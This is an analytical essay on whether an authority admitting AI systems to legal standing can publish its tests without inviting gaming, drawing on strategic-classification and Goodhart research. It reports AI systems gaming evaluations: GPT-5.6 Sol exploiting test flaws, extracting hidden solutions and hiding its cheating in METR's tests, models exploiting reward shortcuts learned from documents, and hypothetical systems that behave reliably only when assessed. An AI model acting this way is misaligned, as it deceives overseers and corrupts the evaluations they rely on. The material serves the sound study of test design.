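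Assigned contracts are a better indicator because performing them is part of what the panel wants to assess. The robotic patient grimaces without feeling pain, but a system can't produce a year of competent bookkeeping without doing the work. It can mislead the panel only about what it would do under other contracts. Later events may expose that mistake, since an admitted system that abandons its contracts will anger its customers. The authority could use such cases to estimate how often its test is wrong, but it has no comparable way to find out that it admitted a system that feels nothing.

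In another respect, trustworthiness is harder to test for than feelings, because the candidates that lack it are the most likely to fake it. A system that would break promises for gain has a reason to look reliable until it is admitted, and it lacks the scruples that might stop it from pretending. A system without feelings has no particular reason to act as if it had them, unless doing so serves some other goal.

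Disclosure probably also matters more for tests of promise-keeping than for tests of feelings, because most people already know the signs associated with feelings, but only the panel knows that it will use a bookkeeping contract with a better offer in month five until it publishes the test. Practice may do some good, though. A system that practises keeping promises might become one that keeps them, whereas learning to describe pain doesn't produce pain. But the panel can't tell from a score of 95 whether a system has come to keep its promises or has only learned to pass the test.

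### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The link between contract performance and reliability can also break when nobody is faking. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship to the goal. In the contract test they would look like this:

- Regressional: some candidates reach 95 partly through luck, such as an easy run of contracts, so the candidates that pass are on average less reliable than their scores suggest.
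- Extremal: contract performance may track reliability among ordinary systems but not among systems that score 100 out of 100, a kind the authority had never seen when it chose the test.
- Causal: the authority, hoping to make candidates more reliable, gives them all software that issues reminders about assigned contracts, and scores rise because of the reminders.
- Adversarial: a developer that wants to shed liability trains its system to recognise assigned contracts and to perform only those.

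Luck affects a secret test as much as a published one, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form as unavoidable with any imperfect measure. The reminder software would distort a secret test too. Adversarial gaming depends much more on disclosure, because the developer has to know or guess which measure the authority will use. Publication probably makes the extremal form more common as well, since developers who know the measure can push scores to levels no system would otherwise reach.

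The damage also depends on how often a score departs very far from the quality it is meant to measure, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score higher eventually becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancies have a long-tailed distribution, meaning that huge ones are uncommon but not negligible. A perfect score on the contract test would be no better a sign of quality than a score of 95 under the weak form, and a worse sign under the strong form, perhaps because the top scorers were mostly systems that excelled at detecting assessments.

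### Learning a task from its description

Andrews and Birch's remark about their own article assumes that a model can act on something it has only read about. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Taken out of context*, using models that are now several generations old. They invented seven chatbots with one habit each. "Pangolin", for example, answers every question in German. They then further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on descriptions of the chatbots, but not on examples of their answers. At test time the model received a chatbot's name and a question in English that did not mention German, and had to answer as that chatbot would, without first writing out any reasoning.

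After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model scored at most 6 per cent, against 2 per cent without the extra training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. When they used 300 rewordings of each description instead, the score rose to 17 per cent. On a harder version that required the model to combine facts from two documents, the best result was 9 per cent. The effect of rewording is awkward for a public authority, because a published rule is reworded whenever journalists summarise it, lawyers explain it to clients, or people argue about it online.

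Berglund and colleagues also rewarded a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, for writing film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10 more. The prompt was in English and named Pangolin, but gave no hint of the bonus. Models that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon switched to German and reached an average reward of 9.16. Models whose training documents left Pangolin out never discovered the bonus and stayed at about 0.95. The experimenters had only rewarded high scores, and the earlier documents led the models to the shortcut. Similarly, a developer who rewarded good performance on practice contracts could end up with a system that exploits the test's weak points, if the system had already trained on an online discussion of them.

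A score of 17 per cent on toy tasks is far from passing an admission test, and Berglund and colleagues did not claim otherwise. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a comparable case outside a designed experiment. GPT-5.2 was working on a programming task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software, as the public release notes state. Those notes were ordinary text, not planted by an experimenter. This is a single transcript, and GPT-5.2, unlike the 2023 models, could reason in writing before answering, so the case cannot be used to estimate how often such recall happens.

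### Exposed answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had used since August 2024 to compare their models. Each task comes from a resolved bug report in a public software project. The model must fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix. In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

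The audit found two problems, the first of which was that models had been exposed to some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific details of the task text. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models succeed more often on tasks they saw in training, and it concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure.

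The other problem was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that the task description did not mention. Because of these faults, the tests rejected correct work, and keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented this.

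So only the exposure depends on disclosure, and the benchmark's publisher did not fully control even that, because the repairs were in the projects' public records before anyone turned them into test items. An admitting authority that copied its contracts from published law reports would have the same problem, even if it kept its list secret.

Faulty test items also increase the advantage of having seen the relevant material before. A model that has never encountered "edit_only" is likely to fail the task however skilled it is, while a model that recalls the release notes can pass. An admission test with such items could admit a candidate because it had seen the right documents and reject a reliable one that hadn't.

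OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found less exposure and no complete fix reproduced word for word. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were faulty (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A review using AI agents and human judgment counted 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some faults let incomplete work pass, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

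The models had improved, and the July audit concerned faulty tasks, so the jump in scores does not prove that publication ruined SWE-bench Pro. In one respect the audit supports publication. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults by reading the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions. If an admitting authority kept all of these secret, outsiders could not check its work in the same way.

### A score that depends on how cheating counts

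In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a result. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the testing software, obtained solutions it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

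METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the figure is more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but that discards the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports a confidence interval running from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so the unflattering result is unlikely to be an exaggeration.)

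This is indirect evidence about publication, because the solutions the model extracted were hidden rather than published. The case does show that a capable system may use scoring information it can access, and publication makes more of that information available. Withholding test items gives little protection if the candidate can access them during the test.

METR wanted to measure skill, and the cheating obscured it. An admission panel testing for reliability would have one advantage over METR, because it could treat an attempt to extract the answers as direct evidence against the candidate. But it would first have to notice the attempt. METR's figures reflect only the cheating it detected, even though it had access to the model's raw written reasoning.

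### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much gaming could matter. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates are trustworthy, and that 95 per cent of them, or 190, pass the test. While the test is secret, 10 per cent of the other 800, or 80, also pass, through luck or faulty items. The panel admits 270 systems, and the probability that any one of them is trustworthy is 190/270, or about 0.70.

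Now the authority publishes the test, and the pass rate among untrustworthy candidates rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The test admits 720 of them along with the same 190 trustworthy candidates, so the probability that an admitted candidate is trustworthy falls to 190/910, or 0.21. The probability for any candidate before testing was 0.20, so a pass is now almost no evidence of trustworthiness.

In general, if *f* is the share of untrustworthy candidates that pass, then

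P(trustworthy, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *f*).

When *f* is about 24 per cent, well below 90 per cent, half of the systems that pass are already untrustworthy. However, only the increase in *f* counts against publication, because the first 80 wrong admissions also happen with the secret test.

Publishing the test also makes failing it weaker evidence that a candidate is untrustworthy. The panel wrongly refuses 10 trustworthy candidates in both cases, but they make up about 1 per cent of the 730 refusals under the secret test and 11 per cent of the 90 refusals under the published one. This matters most on the recognition view, where a refused candidate may already be a person.

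The calculation leaves out the incentive that a published criterion gives developers to build systems that really meet it. Suppose the incentive works so well that half of all candidates are trustworthy when they apply. Then 475 trustworthy systems pass along with 450 others, and the probability that a system that passes is trustworthy is 0.51. A pass still gives the panel hardly any information, but a much larger share of the systems it admits are trustworthy than before. Publication would have to raise the share of trustworthy candidates from 20 to about 69 per cent to match the secret test's 0.70. Nobody knows how large either effect would be in practice.

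## Which published criteria resist gaming

The calculation of what a pass is worth assumed that publishing a test raises the pass rate among untrustworthy candidates from 10 to 90 per cent, but the rise might be much smaller for some criteria. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that governments and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming when they use it to justify secret decision rules. Strandburg, a law professor, told NYU Law that a decision-maker can often build and publish a rule that is harder to game, although people often debate the matter as if the only choices were to hide a rule or let others game it.

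### Three questions about a proxy

Cofone and Strandburg judge the danger of disclosure by how closely a proxy tracks the quality that matters, how easily the people being assessed can change it, and whether changing it leads to wrong decisions. In an example from NYU Law, a software company hires people because they subscribe to computer magazines. A subscription is only loosely related to ability, and anyone can buy one. College grades track ability more closely and take years of work to change.

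Cofone and Strandburg's longest example is an algorithm that helps a parole board estimate whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime. It predicts rearrest from earlier arrests, employment, gang membership and conduct in prison. A prisoner who learns this can't change the board's choice of rearrest as a proxy, and can rarely break into the databases that hold the records. The prisoner can still change their conduct, but someone who leaves a gang and finds a job to look safer has probably become safer. The algorithm may also combine its inputs in such a complicated way that changing one has little effect on the prediction. Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess mortgage applicants, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign that applicants game them.

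Much of this reassurance depends on facts about human beings. Cofone and Strandburg mention a job applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall and gains nothing from learning that the employer prefers tall people. An AI system's conduct has few such fixed features, because its developer can retrain it. A formula's complexity also offers less protection. A prisoner can't coordinate dozens of small changes to satisfy a formula, but training a neural network means making many small changes that together raise a score. If the authority published its scoring program, a developer could run it thousands of times. A candidate may also be able to tamper with the records, since METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to hide what it had done in tests.

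It is harder to judge how closely a proxy tracks a trait in AI candidates than in people. Cofone and Strandburg note that a strong proxy is usually strong for some underlying reason. A person who has performed a hundred contracts usually did so out of habits and scruples that will also govern the next hundred. Training might produce the same record in an AI system without those habits, so a proxy that tracks a trait closely in people could track it less closely in AI systems. Nobody can measure how closely any proxy tracks sentience.

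Some facts about a candidate are hard to alter. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who wants a hardworking supervisor. She can read old performance reviews, announce the promotion and watch who works hard, or ask her employees whether they would work hard if promoted. Asking is nearly worthless, and an employee may work hard for a few weeks after the announcement and then slack off. Reviews written before the announcement avoid this problem. Similarly, an authority could look at how a system treated its customers before anyone knew that this would count, but only if the system was already in use when the authority published the criterion.

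A candidate may correct a wrong decision by altering a proxy. If a reliable system fails because the panel's contracts use an unfamiliar file format, training it on that format makes the result more accurate.

### Moves and countermoves

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) treats gaming as a series of moves in which both sides adapt. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the paper describes how people can avoid assessment, alter their conduct, confuse the assessor with misleading cases, or falsify the data. Cofone and Strandburg regard altered conduct as the main threat and think the other moves are usually impractical or too expensive.

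A drug ring that wants to overwhelm airport searches has to pay many innocent travellers who fit the smugglers' profile, but an AI developer could submit 10,000 slightly different copies of a system at little extra cost, leaving the panel only a few minutes to review each. An application fee would help, though it would also deter small developers. Avoidance is also easy for a system that can tell assigned contracts from ordinary ones.

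Bambauer and Zarsky also note that the designer of a rule can counter gaming by making the rule less transparent, changing it rapidly, collecting more data, making the rule more complex, or relying on factors that are harder to change. Only the last three are compatible with a rule that the authority publishes and then leaves alone. Of these, complexity does little against a developer who can use a training run to game the rule, and it would mostly burden citizens who want to understand the rule.

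The same paper warns that each round of moves takes time, effort and resources, and that some groups are less able or less willing to game than others. It also identifies a benefit of gaming, which gives people some control over the measure by which others judge them. This benefit counts for an AI candidate only if the candidate is the kind of entity whose autonomy matters.

### Setting a pass mark that allows for gaming

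An authority that expects candidates to inflate their scores could demand a higher score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) works out when this succeeds. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon fill their attics with unread books.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting. Contestant reads it and may change its features at a cost that both players know. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant as it was before the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 in the model's units, so Contestant changes its features only if doing so costs less than 2.

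An admission test with a single score makes the reasoning easy to follow. Let *V* be the value of admission to the candidate, *c* the cost of raising its score by one point, and *m* the published pass mark. (The numbers below are invented.) A candidate with an honest score of *s* needs *m* − *s* more points, which cost *c*(*m* − *s*). It buys them if that is less than *V*, which means that

*s* > *m* − *V*/*c*.

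So a published mark of *m* admits every candidate whose honest score is above *m* − *V*/*c*. An authority that wants to admit those above 60 must publish a mark of 60 + *V*/*c*.

If *V* is 100 and *c* is 5, a candidate will game its score by up to 20 points, so the authority must require 80 to keep the effective cutoff at 60. A candidate with an honest score of 61 can reach 80 at a cost of 95, so it does and gets in. One with 59 would face a cost of 105, more than admission is worth, and stays out. At exactly 60 the cost equals the gain, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the candidate then does nothing. Candidates with honest scores between 60 and 80 game the published rule, but the authority still makes the right decisions.

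Raising the pass mark fails when faking costs too little. If *V* is 100 and each faked point costs 0.5, a candidate will fake up to 200 points, and the authority would need a mark of 260 on a scale that ends at 100. Even a candidate with an honest score of zero could reach 100 at a total cost of 50, so no mark on the scale excludes fakers. With *V* at 100, a mark can work only if each faked point costs at least 2.5.

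The authority can also lower *V*. If it granted only a small part of the bundle of rights, worth 10 to the candidate, then a candidate that needs 0.5 of effort per point would gain at most 20 points by gaming, and a pass mark of 80 would work again. Each larger grant would require a different test that is harder to game. This argument for graduated standing doesn't depend on any theory of personhood.

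The cost per point may not be constant in AI training, however. A developer might spend 2,000 on a practice programme after which every copy of its system scores 100. If each admitted candidate is worth 100, the programme is a bad investment for one candidate, but for 50 copies it costs only 40 each. An authority that set its pass mark by what one candidate could afford would set it too low.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much spammers would lose by changing features of their messages, such as removing a link to harmful software. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and those estimates were considerably wrong. That is encouraging, but an AI system that acts reliably until it is admitted loses much less than a spammer, whose message is pointless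 without the link.

The best rule is easy to compute when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the best rule is intractable and also considers a more modest target, a local optimum. A panel can ignore this difficulty if it uses a single score, or several indicators that each cost a fixed amount per point to raise. It can arise when the cost of a change depends on the specific combination of a candidate's starting point and end point.

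Hardt and colleagues hoped their analysis would sometimes yield published rules about as good as secret ones, but accepted that in other cases it might show that secrecy was necessary.

### The burden on honest candidates

A mark of 80 gives the right result only if qualified candidates with scores between 60 and 80 pay to inflate them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost qualified individuals must pay to be accepted. It proves, for a broad class of cost functions, that whenever an institution improves its accuracy by moving away from the mark it would use if nobody gamed, it also increases this burden.

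Suppose the qualified candidates in the worked example have honest scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. With a mark of 60, none of them has to buy points. With a mark of 80, half of them do, and they spend an average of 50 each, so the average burden across all qualified candidates is 25, a quarter of what admission is worth. Milli and colleagues recommend considering marks in between. A mark of 70 would cut the average burden to 6.25 but would let in unqualified candidates with honest scores between 50 and 60.

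In the model, inflating a score takes only money or effort, but scruples can also deter a system from doing it. In a test of promise-keeping or moral inclination, a higher pass mark can therefore select against the quality it is supposed to protect. A system with an honest score of 70 and strong scruples might refuse to inflate its score and fail, while one with an honest score of 65 and weaker scruples would inflate its score and pass.

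Milli and colleagues also show that a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between groups when qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores or find it harder to raise them. In the 301,536 American credit scores they studied, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the threshold for a loan increased the relative burden on creditworthy Black borrowers.

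Small developers could be in a similar position. If each extra point takes them 10 units of resources instead of 5, their candidates can gain only 10 points, and a pass mark of 80 shuts out qualified systems with honest scores from 60 to 70. On the recognition view, some of those systems may be persons, and they would fail because their developers had less computing power. A system with an unusual design might also score low if the authority had developed its contracts by observing conventional systems.

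### Signals that cost the wrong candidate more

Raising the pass mark fails when every candidate can easily fake the quality being tested, so the authority needs a sign that is harder to produce for candidates who lack the quality. The economist Michael Spence described this condition in a 1973 article on job markets, where he argued that a qualification can separate able workers from others if the able ones find it easier to acquire.

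The condition follows from two inequalities. Suppose that a reliable candidate pays *a* for each unit of some sign and an unreliable one pays *b*, and that admission is worth *V* to both. The authority admits any candidate that shows *x* units. The reliable candidate will show them if *ax* < *V*, and the unreliable one will stay away if *bx* > *V*. Both hold only if

*V*/*b* < *x* < *V*/*a*,

and such an *x* exists only if *b* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 2, *b* is 5 and *V* is 100, any requirement between 20 and 50 units separates the two. If both candidates pay the same, either both show the sign or neither does, and the authority learns nothing.

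Admission may be worth more to the unreliable candidate, since it might use its new contracts and property in ways the reliable one would not. If it gains 300 where the reliable candidate gains 100, its cost per unit has to be more than three times the reliable candidate's.

**Posted bonds.** The candidate or its developer deposits a sum and loses it if the authority finds that the system has broken a commitment. If this happens to 2 per cent of reliable systems and 50 per cent of unreliable ones, their expected costs are those percentages of the bond. With *V* at 100, any bond between 200 and 5,000 would then deter unreliable systems but not reliable ones. If the authority discovers only one broken commitment in ten, the bond must be between 2,000 and 50,000, which some honest developers could not raise. A bond also fails to deter a system that expects to gain more from one betrayal than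 the bond is worth. Bonds are useless for testing sentience, because no event could show that the candidate had never felt anything and should lose its deposit.

**Liability insurance.** An authority could require candidates to hold insurance at a premium below a published limit. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to examine each system closely. But they would face the panel's original problem of distinguishing reliable systems from unreliable ones. For a new kind of system with no claims history, they might charge every candidate the same premium, which would not show which ones were reliable. A published rule that relied on premiums would also leave the actual test to a private company, which could keep it secret. Cofone and Strandburg recount how the Consumers Union tried to see the scoring models of AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm,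 and how the insurers kept them confidential as trade secrets.

A published criterion can resist gaming by requiring a long record of contracts kept despite better offers. A system that would normally drop a contract for a better offer loses money each time it keeps one to build a record. If each offer is worth 2 more than the contract, forty refusals cost it 80, so gaming is still worthwhile for an admission worth 100. Sixty refusals cost it 120, so it does better to take the offers. A reliable system would have refused them anyway, so the test costs it nothing extra. The money forgone matters much more than the elapsed time, because a developer can run many contracts in parallel.

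The offers and the customers have to be real. Sellers on shopping sites pay for fake reviews, and a developer could likewise set up companies to hire its own system and pretend to tempt it. A record supports conclusions only about stakes of roughly the size it contains. Sixty refusals of an extra 2 are little evidence that a system would refuse 10,000, and the system might be waiting for an offer that large.

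**Self-reports** do not resist gaming, because an unreliable system can say "I keep my promises" almost as easily as a reliable one. Economists call this cheap talk. A penalty for false statements would give the unreliable system a reason not to make the claim, but then the penalty, rather than the statement, would distinguish the two systems, much as a bond would. Neither a penalty nor a bond would help with reports of feelings.

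Indicators read from a model's internals would satisfy Spence's condition only if it cost a developer more to produce the relevant pattern in a model that lacks the quality than in one that has it.

### Giving less weight to data that candidates can manipulate

If an authority can't find enough signals that are hard to fake, it may have to use some evidence that candidates can fake. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that it should give such evidence less weight than seems statistically justified.

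In one model, a decision-maker sees a candidate's score and makes an award in proportion to it. Candidates differ in their natural score, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and in their ability to game. Each candidate inflates its score by its gaming ability multiplied by the weight the award rule gives the score. Increasing that weight therefore makes the score less informative about the natural score.

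If an authority measures systems before anyone cares about the result and finds that the score matches the quality perfectly, it gives the score a weight of 1. Candidates respond by gaming the score. The authority then finds a weaker relationship in new data and lowers the weight, so candidates game a little less. Eventually the weight settles at a level that fits the data it produces. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, this level is 0.68, but the most accurate weight is 0.59.

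| Weight on the score | How the authority arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | It assumes that nobody will game | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It keeps adjusting until the weight fits the data | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the most accurate weight | 0.29 |

The errors in the table come from putting each weight into their formula. An authority that ignores gaming does no better here than one that ignores the score. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 brings a smaller gain. At 0.68 the authority is already making the best use of its data, so a slightly lower weight wastes very little information, while the reduction in gaming makes all the scores more informative.

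If candidates respond to the rule ten times as strongly, the best weight under the same formula is about 0.16 and the error is 0.77. Even at that weight, the score is nearly useless to the authority. Unreliable candidates are probably more eager to game than reliable ones. Frankel and Kartik find that when manipulation is heavy, such a link between low quality and high gaming ability lowers the best weight further.

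The authority has to keep the weight it sets. Once it has set the weight at 0.59 and candidates have cut back on gaming, the new data would justify a weight of 0.74. Developers with high-scoring systems would point this out, and if the authority raised the weight, the gaming would return. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the weights in a statute. Publishing the weights improves accuracy because developers will spend less on inflating a score only if they know it counts for less.

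Frankel and Kartik present their result as qualitative, and their model concerns awards that vary by degree, so it suits a graduated scheme better than a single decision to admit or refuse. Applied loosely to the signs above, it suggests that a panel should give almost no weight to self-reports, some to assigned contracts, and most to verified records and bonds.

### When adapting to a criterion is improvement

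The candidates discussed so far changed their scores without improving, but a good criterion could give them a reason to improve. Cofone and Strandburg describe a borrower who learns what raises a credit score and starts paying her debts on time. She does it for the score, but she also becomes a safer borrower, and they don't count this as gaming.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who screens applicants on two features. The first makes workers more productive and takes effort to acquire. The second is merely more common among talented people, and anyone who knows about it can copy it with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, talented applicants stand out through the second feature and have little reason to work on the first. When the employer publishes the rule, everyone copies the second feature, so talented applicants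 have to invest in the first to stand out.

If one group of applicants can invest in the feature with much less effort than the other, the employer can tell the two groups apart. If the difference is small, both groups invest and the employer hires both. The employer may still gain if the feature raises productivity enough, but applicants are often worse off because of the extra effort.

Something similar could happen with AI systems. If a panel noticed that dependable systems tend to confirm deadlines in writing, and published this as a criterion, every system would start confirming deadlines and developers would have to compete on dependability. But Wang and colleagues assume that the employer can observe the productive feature itself, and the admitting authority can't observe dependability directly. If all its measures are like confirming deadlines, each will stop identifying dependable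 systems once published, and developers will have nothing better to compete on.

To tell improvement from gaming, the authority could compare a system with a copy that its developer saved before practice began. For example, the earlier copy might perform 70 out of 100 contracts of the published type and 70 out of 100 of a very different type, such as looking after a customer's archive with no one checking. After practice, the system performs 95 of the published type. If it also performs about 93 of the other type, practice has probably made it more reliable in general. If it performs only 71, it has learned to do well only on the published type. A result of 82 would suggest some of each, and the authority could credit the system with the smaller gain of 12 points.

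The developer must not know the second type of contract in advance, or it would train the system for that too. It might also hand over a deliberately weakened earlier copy, so the authority would need copies that someone else had held since before the practice. The authority could also train the system briefly on unrelated work and check whether it still keeps its commitments. Conduct that disappears after a little retraining would give a counterparty little reassurance, whatever had produced it.

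These comparisons can expose a system that has learned a narrow skill. They are much weaker against a system that recognises every kind of assessment and behaves well in all of them, because its scores would rise on both types of contract, as a reformed system's would. The authority would then have to rely on stakes high enough that a system would have to give up a lot to fake good behaviour.

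## Secret criteria and what secrecy costs

A developer that knows which second type of contract a panel will use for comparison can train its system for that type too. Even an authority that prefers openness therefore has a reason to keep part of its criterion secret. Whether secrecy improves its decisions depends on which layer of the criterion it hides, from whom, and how long the secret lasts.

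### What an authority can hide, and from whom

Secrecy about one layer leaves people with a different amount of knowledge than secrecy about another.

| Secret layer | What outsiders can still know | How the secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Which systems passed | People compare the systems that passed with those that failed |
| Indicator | The quality required | Candidates notice what kind of task the panel sets |
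| Test items | The quality and the kind of task | Candidates see the items when they take the test |
| Threshold | Everything except the pass mark | Developers apply repeatedly and compare results |

Hiding the standard prevents little gaming, because any developer would guess that an authority wants AI systems to keep promises and avoid harm. Hiding the threshold also prevents little gaming when faking is cheap. In the earlier example, each faked point cost 0.5 and admission was worth 100, so a developer that didn't know the threshold could still profit by faking a perfect score for at most 50.

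A secret indicator is more useful than a published one. If a developer doesn't know whether the panel will look at contracts, customer complaints or how a system treats other AI systems, it has to make its system look dependable in all three. The easiest way to do that may be to make the system dependable.

The danger of gaming justifies hiding a criterion only from the developer and the candidate, who could use it to game the test. The public mostly can't game the test, but the criterion has to be hidden from them too, because a developer can read whatever the public can. This danger is a poor reason to withhold a criterion from a court, since judges don't train AI systems and can examine documents in private. The worst arrangement would be to tell only developers, in confidence, because they could then game the test and outsiders would have no way to notice.

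### The price of opacity

Hiding a rule can increase the number of wrong decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare a decision-maker who publishes a rule with one who applies the same rule in secret. Both have designed the rule to withstand candidates who know it, as Jury does in the model by Hardt and colleagues. When the rule is secret, candidates have to guess it from whatever they can find out, such as which earlier candidates passed. The price of opacity is the difference between the two error rates:

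price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*).

Here *f* is the rule the authority applies and *g* is the candidates' guess at that rule. The first term is the error rate when candidates respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the authority makes more mistakes when it hides its rule than when it publishes it.

The earlier example of a pass mark shows how this can happen. An authority that wanted systems with honest scores above 60 made no mistakes by publishing a mark of 80. Now suppose that it hides the mark, that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that candidates conclude from past results that the mark is 79. A candidate with an honest score of 65 raises its score by 14 points to 79 and fails by one point. A candidate with an honest score of 79 sees no need to raise it and also fails. Every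 candidate between 60 and 80 fails, although all of them are qualified. They make up a fifth of all candidates, so the price of opacity is 0.20, even though the guess was wrong by only one point.

Guessing too high does less damage here. If candidates think the mark is 85, those with honest scores between 60 and 65 decide it would take too much effort to reach and don't try. The loss is then 0.05.

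A small error in the guess can have a large effect because many candidates who game the criteria gain just enough points to reach the mark they expect. If that mark is slightly too low, they all fail. Ghalme and colleagues prove that every candidate whose result changes would have passed under the published rule and fails under the secret one. Some of those candidates may be unqualified, so secrecy corrects a mistake. But the new mistakes are all wrongful refusals, which are more serious than wrongful admissions if the candidate may already be a person.

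Secrecy can also reduce errors when a rule was designed without accounting for gaming. Suppose the authority had ignored gaming and published a mark of 60. Candidates with honest scores between 40 and 60 would raise their scores enough to get in, and the error rate would be 20 per cent. If the authority hid that mark and candidates guessed 50, all the qualified candidates and none of the unqualified ones would get in, so the error rate would fall to zero.

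Ghalme and colleagues show that hiding a rule must increase errors when it changes the result for more than twice as many candidates as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 3 of every 100 candidates, and hiding it changes the result for 10. At most 3 of those changes can correct mistakes, so at least 7 create new ones, and the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

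They also ran a simulation on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending site. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of applications and decisions, guessed the rule, and changed details such as credit-card use to fit the guess. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples.

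Prosper's records include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could also work out what particular users would have learned from their contacts. One woman would have got a loan with her original application. But lenders had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she would have guessed the rule badly, changed her application and lost the loan. With AI systems, the applicant in her position would probably be a small developer applying for the first time, while a large company could learn from dozens of earlier applications.

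These results depend on the authority setting its hidden rule as if candidates knew it. An authority that could predict their guesses about the rule would set a different one and might do better. Ghalme and colleagues also analyse that case but consider it less realistic, because a decision-maker who hides a rule usually doesn't know what people believe about it.

Another limit is that the argument from the price of opacity is weakest for the AI systems that most worry defenders of secrecy, those that can fake published marks so easily that none of them works. The condition for a positive price is easiest to meet when the published rule makes few mistakes. With these systems the rule makes many mistakes, so secrecy has more to correct.

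### When candidates know the earlier rules

An authority that decides on candidates year after year will revise its criteria, and candidates will learn from the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who hides the current rule from candidates who know all the previous ones. Its example is university admissions, where applicants often know past cutoff scores.

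In Shao and colleagues' model, candidates respond to a weighted average of the past rules. The most recent rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. A high γ means that candidates still give a lot of weight to old rules. In the worst case, a decision-maker that hides each rule makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one that announces it in advance, or *k* times as many, where *k* is a second factor, depending on the circumstances.

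If γ is 0.5, the first factor is 2, and if γ is 0.9, it is 10. Roughly, candidates keep responding to outdated rules for some time after the authority corrects them, so the authority can't quickly see the correction's effect. The second factor, *k*, is the largest number of different starting points from which candidates can end up looking the same. If developers can train 50 different kinds of system to produce the same contract record, *k* is at least 50. The authority then learns little from a mistake, because it can't tell which kind of system it was wrong about.

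Several assumptions make secrecy look worse in this result than it might in ordinary experience. The result describes the worst possible sequence of candidates and covers only decision-makers whose method involves no chance. The second factor can also appear when the rule is public, if candidates who can't pass change their features anyway. Another assumption is that some rule under consideration would classify every candidate correctly, so a decision-maker that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it kept the rule secret.

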